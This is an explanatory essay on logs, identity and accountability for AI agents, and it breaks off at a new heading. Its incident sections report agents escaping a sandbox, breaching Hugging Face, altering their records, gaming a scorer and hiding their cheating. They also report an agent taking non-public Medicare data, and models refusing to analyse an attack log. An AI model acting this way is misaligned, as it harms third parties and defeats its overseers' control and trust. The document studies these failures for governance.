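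A dishonest owner could still keep two logs, one to show the bank and one to show the customer, each with a valid chain. To detect this, PeerReview sends all of a computer's signed fingerprints to the same set of witnesses, which are other computers assigned to check it. The witnesses request the log entries that connect the fingerprints, which the owner cannot supply because no single chain can contain fingerprints from two different logs.

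### What a valid chain can hide

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the shop's software recorded a $45 refund when $450 went out, the chain would preserve the false entry. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Catching that error takes outside information, such as readings from nearby stations.

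Missing entries are a similar problem. PeerReview partly solves it by making both the sender and the receiver of each message sign that they have logged it. The shop could not then hide a payment order it had sent to an honest bank, because the bank would have the shop's signature. But no second party signs for events that happen entirely on the shop's own systems, such as a manager clicking "approve" without reading. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that records written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing.

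Automatic checks of a record's format don't help much either. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran them through a standard format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Because Brandes planted the defects, the results don't measure how often real records are defective.

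A little evidence about real records comes from a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes summarises. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into flattering categories or falsified entries. People have an obvious motive to do this when a record may be used against them, and the engineer then looks for the fault in the wrong place. This seems to me the most serious conflict between the two purposes, and hash chains do not prevent it.

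### One log for faults and for blame

Computer scientists worked on shared records of this kind long before language models could take actions such as issuing refunds. Yumerefendi and Chase (2004) proposed that network services keep signed records of their actions and snapshots of their internal state. The same records could be used to detect tampering, check that a service was behaving consistently and prove who was responsible when it wasn't.

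*Strong Accountability for Network Storage*, by Yumerefendi and Chase, presents CATS, a file store built on this principle. Users sign every change they make, and the server regularly publishes a signed fingerprint of everything it holds. Users and server need separate signing keys, because with a shared password either side could forge the other's messages. A CATS server can still discard someone's changes, but it risks exposure if it does.

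An auditor in CATS tests randomly chosen points in a file's history. If a server had falsified 5% of the points in that history, 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^20), and 60 tests would have a 95% chance. The server cannot predict which points the auditor will pick, so it has to keep evidence for all of them.

PeerReview's witnesses also check whether a computer did its job correctly. They fetch its log, start a fresh copy of the official software from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log. A mismatch proves that the computer was faulty, and a computer that behaved correctly can use its log to clear itself. If a computer doesn't hand over its log, the witnesses can't prove a fault, since the network may just be slow. Until it responds, they mark it as suspect and other computers can refuse to deal with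 it.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on an email system that spread its files over many users' computers. Three faulty computers that held copies of a file replied that it did not exist. Without PeerReview, they could have kept doing this indefinitely, slowing every request for the file. With PeerReview, the other computers identified all three after their first false reply and stopped using them, and the system restored the file from its archive. The other computers thus used the same evidence to assign blame and to repair the service. The evidence did not show whether the owners had sabotaged their computers or merely failed to fix a bug, which a court would want to know.

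The checking created substantial overhead. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request on the hardware of the time. When each file server had two witnesses, it handled about a third of its usual load, because it was also rechecking the work of two others. Servers could postpone these checks until a quiet period. In the email system, assigning five witnesses to each computer raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

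Accepting a small risk of missing a fault makes large networks much cheaper to check. Suppose at most a tenth of 1,000 computers are faulty. To guarantee that every faulty computer has at least one honest witness, each computer needs 100 witnesses. If the operators accept a probability P of 1% that some computer has only faulty witnesses, the number each one needs is

ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

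where N is the number of computers and φ is the faulty share. This comes to five.

PeerReview requires software that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. AI agents generally don't do this, as Rabanser and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Haeberlen and colleagues handle unpredictable events by recording them and reusing the record in the replay. A shop could likewise log the model's replies and replay only the ordinary software around the model. That would show whether the payment software correctly carried out the model's command to refund $450. A person would still have to judge whether the command made sense.

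### Which agent, and on whose behalf

A signature on a log entry shows which key signed it. As Yumerefendi and Chase point out, it doesn't prove that the key's owner intended the action, because someone may have stolen the key or taken over the owner's software. Companies also have many keys to track. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), the identities that software uses to log in outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1, counting ordinary automated accounts as well as AI agents.

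*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent instance its own identifier. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. The model's name alone would not identify an instance, since thousands of copies may be working for different people at once.

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company, then attaching it to an agent or its actions. It can work like a car's number plate, which everyone can see while the owner's name stays in a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only for a good reason, such as legal action.

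Suppose the shop's agent creates a helper agent to issue the refund. The payment company sees only the login token that the helper used. Chan and colleagues note that such tokens work for one service at a time and do not link a helper to the agent that created it. An identifier that included this link would let an investigator trace the refund from the helper to the first agent, and identity binding would connect that agent to the shop. Because software can create, copy and delete helpers within moments, permanent credentials are impractical and each helper needs a temporary one.

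Even with perfect records, the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employed them both could all bear some responsibility. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to particular roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. For example, the shop could make the head of customer service accountable for every refund under $500, whichever agent issued it.

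Identifiers also create risks. Thieves can steal them, and an attacker who learns which websites a particular agent visits can plant malicious instructions there. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity can endanger people or discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

An identifier could also carry certificates stating, for instance, which tools an agent can use or how closely people supervise it. These certificates are only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. Chan and colleagues cite the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't.

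### Records from before the refund

The log of the refund starts when the customer writes in, but the cause may be months older. Someone may have decided during a busy December that refunds under $500 needed no approval. In Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), traceability therefore means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connecting those records to the aims of whoever governs it.

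In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) turn a similar idea into a method they call reviewability. They borrow it from English administrative law, in which courts can review the whole process behind a public body's decision. An organisation using this method divides its process into stages, from commissioning the system to investigating its decisions, and works out which records each stage needs.

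They argue that explanations of a model's workings often miss the real problem, which may lie in a bad assumption or in what people used the model for. Often the relevant facts are missing because the staff never thought to write them down, not because anyone concealed them. Incomplete records can also mislead. If the shop has detailed records only about the model, its engineers will probably spend their time on the model, even if the $500 limit was at fault.

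Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything. Doing so raises privacy and surveillance concerns, and a forum may learn less from a large volume of files than from a few relevant pages. Some organisations deliberately overwhelm the forum with material.

According to Brandes, the record of a single decision should let a reader explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't cover, work through it again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. An entry that reads "refund approved" fails this test because it doesn't show whether the manager checked the amount or only confirmed that the customer was owed something. Brandes also wants the decision-maker to write the record at the time of the decision, since readers can't distinguish a later explanation from an excuse. American courts similarly judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

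Real records often fall short of this. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and the platforms send these statements to a public database. Brandes drew up ten questions that a decision record should answer and found that the database's format fully covered four, partly covered two and left out four, including how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 real statements, the free text did not explain why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked its work.

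### Where the two needs differ

| | To fix faults | To establish who answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampling or completeness** | A random sample is enough to measure a common fault | Every action that someone might dispute |
| **Retention** | Until engineers have reproduced and fixed the fault | Until the time for complaints and claims has run out |
| **Who may read** | Engineers | The forum as well, and the person affected, for their own case |
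| **Who may edit** | Engineers can clean up a working copy | Nobody, so corrections go in as new entries |
| **Privacy** | Engineers can usually work without names | Someone must be able to recover the names |
| **Cost** | Mostly detailed storage and rerunning cases | Mostly signatures, outside witnesses and long storage |

An engineer can estimate an agent's error rate from a few hundred random conversations, but a customer with a complaint needs the record of one particular conversation. Since nobody knows in advance which one that will be, the shop has to keep all its records, though it can save money by examining only a sample of them, as CATS auditors do.

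Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least some months, much longer than any breakdown is likely to last. Yumerefendi and Chase suggest that a community could set its own "statute of limitations" on how far back an audit may go. Old logs may lose their value to engineers sooner, because engineers can't rerun a case once the developer has withdrawn the model, but a court can still use them to establish that the refund went out.

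To protect a customer's privacy, the shop can delete a message without breaking the hash chain, as long as it keeps the message's fingerprint. In PeerReview's formula, each link depends on that fingerprint, H(c_k), and not directly on the content. If the content is short, such as an amount of money, someone could recover it from the fingerprint by trying every possible value, so the software should add a long random number before hashing and delete that number along with the content.

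Wider access also makes privacy harder to protect. Any computer in PeerReview can inspect another's log, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving the parts of a system that handle private information out of it. Their email test covered how computers stored and delivered files, but not the software that encrypted the messages. Private information is harder to separate out in a customer-service agent, because the private conversation is often the evidence. The shop would have to restrict who can open the content and give outsiders only the fingerprints until a dispute arises.

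### What governments and companies now expect

In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes and researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The meeting also led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it is working and afterwards.

Under the logging principle, companies that build agents should make them log their inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans they rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and use them to raise alarms. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their separate logs consistent. Under a companion principle on identity, records should show which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Neither principle is legally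 binding.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its record-keeping duty covers only systems it classes as high-risk, in areas where failures could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside that class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote in April 2026 that the main high-risk requirements would take effect on 2 August 2026. However, the EU amended the Act in 2026, and the current deadlines are in the amended text.

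*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks that an assessor can carry out. One check is to confirm that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. It comes from a manual for auditors, whereas Article 12 of the Act requires only automatic recording. A company that wants its logs to convince a sceptical court would still be wise to follow the manual.

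The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. To provide one, the company would need a record of what its staff did with the system's output, in addition to a list of tool calls and times. Many logging systems do not capture what staff do with the output because it happens outside the software.

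## Investigating failures and deciding who answers for them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Hugging Face soon had a detailed record of what the agents had done, but for about a week after the breach neither company realised that the agents were OpenAI's.

### The breach of Hugging Face

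OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never planned to release, could exploit security flaws. The agents worked on a benchmark called ExploitGym inside a sandbox that should have isolated them from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards, which would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

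Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and they advise other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

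*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from the agents' logs on a sandbox they had used. The logs were good enough to show which systems needed repair, but not who was behind the intrusion. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had driven the agents, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker.

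OpenAI's report gives the dates on its side.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
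| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym test |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its models were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues propose might have saved some of that week, though agents that escaped a sandbox could well have dropped them.

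OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June, so better logs would not have fixed the earlier failures. The people in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant, and the report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face followed its first disclosure with a technical account in late July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a statement on 21 July that its models were responsible, and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's account includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all prose and omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. That prompt matters for deciding who answers for the attack because it shows what OpenAI told the agents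 to do.

### What the outside investigators could and could not examine

On the same day as OpenAI's report, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a longer outside report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. They also confirmed that agents were instructed to solve each task only in the intended way.

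OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get those answers accepted. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The difference matters to an engineer because hiding the solutions more carefully would have done little to stop agents that didn't need them.

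A few weeks earlier, METR had set out what a proper investigation of such an incident would require, which was much more than the team got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

| | METR's proposal | What the team had |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
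| **Records** | Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board |
| **Staff** | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| **Training data** | Searches for similar behaviour during training | None |
| **Time** | Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI |

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the team could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. The team took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model for its analysis.

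Some of the records were unreliable because agents had altered them. There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, even though it was one of the two models under investigation. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They still think they could not have investigated so quickly without AI.

Under these terms, the team could explain what the agents did much better than it could judge whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly. Wijk and colleagues could ask questions, as a forum in Bovens's sense does, but OpenAI's conduct before and after the attack was mostly out of scope, and they had no power to demand documents. American state governments have that power. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August,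 and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

### The Medicare breach

An earlier break-in went unnoticed for much longer. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

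OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI attributes its delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

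The direct harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor. But this time the victim had not detected anything. The government learned of the breach 83 days later, only because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to notify it, which no Australian law specifically required. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that such notifications were at their discretion, and that they would welcome a legal duty.

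### Learning from a failure and punishing it

Investigators need people to talk, but people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat of July would want to ask the staff who let the test continue on 27 June what they saw, what they thought the alert meant, and whether stopping a test would have been awkward. A lawyer for someone harmed by the breach could use the same answers to argue that OpenAI was careless.

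Many software companies investigate failures through blameless reviews. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the practice. After an outage, the team writes an account of what happened and what it will change, and assumes that everyone did their best with the information they had. If an employee deleted a database with one mistyped command, the reviewers ask why one command could do so much damage. The employee can then admit the mistake without fearing for their job, although the company's promise not to punish them doesn't bind a court.

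In aviation, the law provides some of that protection. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule and sends a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension as well, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, but only if the violation was inadvertent.

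Accident investigations are also separate from lawsuits. Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The ban covers the Board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but its investigators' separate factual reports are admissible. A family suing over a death can therefore use the facts but has to find its own experts to argue about fault.

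Computer security shows how fear of blame can get in the way of repairs when there are no such rules. American companies often hire breach investigators through their lawyers, because courts may then treat the findings as confidential legal material. OpenAI used a similar arrangement after the July breach, when outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted its lawyers. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the security researchers Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about the practice for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports or recommending improvements, in case someone suing the company obtained them.

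Victims who have lost money or private data because of an agent, however, need evidence, and the developer usually has most of it. A family can have its own expert examine an aircraft's wreckage, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's transcripts. An AI version of the American aviation rule should therefore protect staff who report honest mistakes, and perhaps the investigators' opinions, while leaving logs and prompts available to claimants. If the rule protected everything a company disclosed, the company could escape a claim by publishing the evidence first.

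New EU rules on defective products make it easier for victims to prove their case. They cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so these rules would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

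Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach. One recommendation is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. Another is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed.

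Those two ideas are compatible if the protection covers the act of reporting and the offence covers earlier carelessness. But if Australia introduces the penalties before the protection, companies will have less reason to volunteer near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, observes that the legislation the government announced on the same day doesn't mention limits on the use of incident reports.

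### Current duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers of very large models to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

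- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

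Nobody died or was injured in either breach, so a duty to report them could only come from the deception clause. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers the July agents, which got around OpenAI's controls but were mostly working to fool an automatic scorer. The clause very probably doesn't cover the Medicare breach.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

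The July attack looks like a five-day case, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, they may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, powered only about 5% of the agents.

Deadlines like these would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay, because they run from the day a developer becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and that record. If a developer never searches its logs, the deadline never starts to run, so a reporting duty works much better alongside a duty to monitor.

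### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Even when investigators can fully explain a failure, it can be unclear whether anyone deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. We hold people responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing roughly what a machine will do and being able to change it. The maker of an ordinary machine has that knowledge, but a machine that keeps learning acquires behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame them, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

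One weakness in this argument is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for keeping it there. OpenAI could not have predicted the route its agents took to Hugging Face. But it had told them to pursue advanced attacks, turned off safeguards, relied on a sandbox and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Matthias's responsibility gap is much narrower if we ask whether those choices were reasonable.

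Talk of machines going rogue makes the gap seem wider than it is. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), a collection of scientists' comments on the July breach, one expert warned against using "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility away from institutions. Nissenbaum made the same complaint much earlier about blaming the computer.

The opposite danger is that too much blame falls on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator, who may have had little control over it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle a confusing situation.

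A 2018 crash in Arizona closely fits the pattern. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber for weak risk assessment and poor driver supervision. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

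The driver was inattentive, so some of the blame was fair. But people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and employers should plan for that. The same problem could arise for an employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day. If a company adds a human approver mainly to have someone to blame, it gains little safety and is unfair to that employee.

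### DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is less concerned with who deserves blame than with whether the prospect of blame can prevent a harmful action. The paper starts from the reasons we trust human operators. We trust them partly for their good character, but also because they know before they act that they could lose their job, reputation or freedom for misconduct.

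DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent has no such stake. An agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing could loosen a numerical tolerance, so that the run finishes but the error stays hidden. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. If the agent does it, engineers may retrain it or take away its permissions, and the laboratory may suffer, but the agent had no reason to fear any of this beforehand. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry, meaning that the consequences fall on people and institutions and never on the component that chose the action.

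DeBardeleben concludes that society should govern autonomous AI as a matter of infrastructure reliability, by building into the surrounding system the restraint that fear of consequences gives a person. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should test changes where they can do no harm, get independent approval for sensitive ones and keep a record of what it did. People should be able to undo its actions. These controls should be stricter when the agent could do more harm or the harm would be harder to reverse, so an assistant that only summarises logs needs little control. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or whether people behave better than machines, and DeBardeleben accepts that alignment training improves behaviour.

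DeBardeleben considers the objection that corporate liability already does this job. Nobody tries to hold an autopilot or a medical device to account. Instead, the law makes companies pay for the harm their products do, and companies respond by making them safer. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this, but replies that liability settles who pays after a failure, and something else has to prevent the bad action.

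The reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. A company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to install exactly the controls that DeBardeleben recommends, so liability could still be all that the law needs to supply. Whether it is enough depends on how likely the company is to pay. Suppose a control costs $300,000 a year and prevents one incident a year that would do $1 million of harm. Society gains from the control. If victims can trace only a quarter of such incidents to the company and recover their losses, the company expects to save just $250,000, and it loses money by installing the control. In general, liability gives a company enough reason to prevent a harm only if

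q × H > C

where q is the chance that it has to pay, H is the harm and C is the cost of prevention. The Medicare breach suggests that q can be low for AI agents, since the victim noticed nothing. Logs, identifiers and reporting duties raise q, so liability depends on the same records as everything else.

A second objection is that all this is ordinary operations safety under a new name. DeBardeleben concedes that the objection has force because the controls are familiar, but replies that they gain an additional role once software chooses its own actions, because they apply the company's responsibility before an action as well as after it. This description is fair, but it doesn't give engineers any new controls to build.

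The July breach is a better answer to the objection. Operations teams mostly plan for accidents, breakdowns and outside attackers, because their own software doesn't normally look for ways around its limits. OpenAI's agents did, and OpenAI now advises organisations in its report to assume that models may attack the controls themselves. The objection is right that the methods come from existing security engineering, but treating one's own software as a possible intruder is a real change in practice.

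The asymmetry also explains less of the July breach than one might expect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no careers at stake, as DeBardeleben's theory predicts. But the people who decided on 27 June that the test could continue had jobs and reputations to lose. Fear of consequences can make people more careful, but it doesn't help them interpret an alert. Human accountability did not prevent the mistake in this case, probably because the people responsible didn't recognise the danger.

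Developers might try to remove the asymmetry by building AI systems that care about their own future and therefore fear penalties. DeBardeleben thinks this would be risky, because such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects. The July agents' behavior offers some support for that worry. They expected the scorer to fail them if it caught them cheating, and many responded by looking for ways to hide the cheating.

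### Whether liability and insurance improve reliability

There is little direct evidence on whether liability makes AI systems more reliable, so most of what we know comes from other industries, where the findings are mixed. In 1994, the US Congress largely freed the makers of small aircraft from lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of that limit. They found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed the limit, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer took more care.

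Manufacturers' liability may still be useful. The planes had already left the factory, so the study could not show how the prospect of lawsuits had affected their design. It does show that liability changes the behaviour of everyone who can prevent an accident. Making developers pay for every failure of an agent would give deployers less reason to restrict its permissions or check its work, while making deployers pay for everything would give developers less reason to fix the model. The law should probably divide the cost according to who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, which again requires good records.

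The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny, argues that the largest AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and he wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. At the other extreme, a small company with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, even if its agent does $50 million of damage.

Insurance can help with the small companies by making sure money is available for victims. It may also improve reliability if insurers charge less to customers who take precautions. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to new customers who let a device record their driving. Drivers became about 30% safer while the device was recording. An insurer could make a similar offer to a company that shares its agents' logs, though a company might respond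 quite differently from a driver.

Pricing AI insurance is simple if failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 claim over its AI customer-service agent. The expected annual cost is $10,000 per shop, or $10 million in total. If a spending limit on the agent would halve the risk, the insurer could take up to $5,000 off the annual premium of any shop that installs one, and a shop would install one if it cost less than the discount.

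Two of those assumptions may not hold for AI. The insurer has to estimate the 2% from past claims, which may not predict the failures of a model that its developer updates every few months. Failures may also be far from independent. If all 1,000 shops use the same model and an update makes it approve fraudulent refunds, they could all claim in the same week, and the insurer would owe $500 million instead of $10 million. An insurer can respond by capping its cover or excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A shop whose insurer has adopted those clauses needs separate cover or has to bear the loss itself.

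## Training models to behave well and to report their own failures

A developer that expects to pay for its model's failures has good reason to improve the model itself. The usual method is alignment training, which aims to make the model behave according to human intentions and rules.

### How alignment training works

The simplest method uses examples. Someone writes a good reply to a request, such as a polite refusal to refund an item the customer never bought, and the training software adjusts the model to make that reply more likely. After many thousands of examples, the model also handles requests that nobody wrote a reply for.

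Writing good replies is slow, and people find it easier to choose the better of two. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies of its own, the reward model or another program scores them, and the software makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely.

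The model learns whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right.

Developers also train models on written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both documents are provisional, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI wrote its document for models at most three months ahead. An automated judge can score replies against the principles, or the model can learn to quote and apply them before it acts. If the principles are published, a forum can also judge the model's actions against them.

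Training is attractive mainly because it affects every use of the model. A manager who approves refunds checks only the ones sent for approval, and each check costs money. A model that has learned not to refund $450 for a $45 headset doesn't need anyone to watch for that mistake, and the developer pays for most of the training before release.

### Defence training that made agents worse

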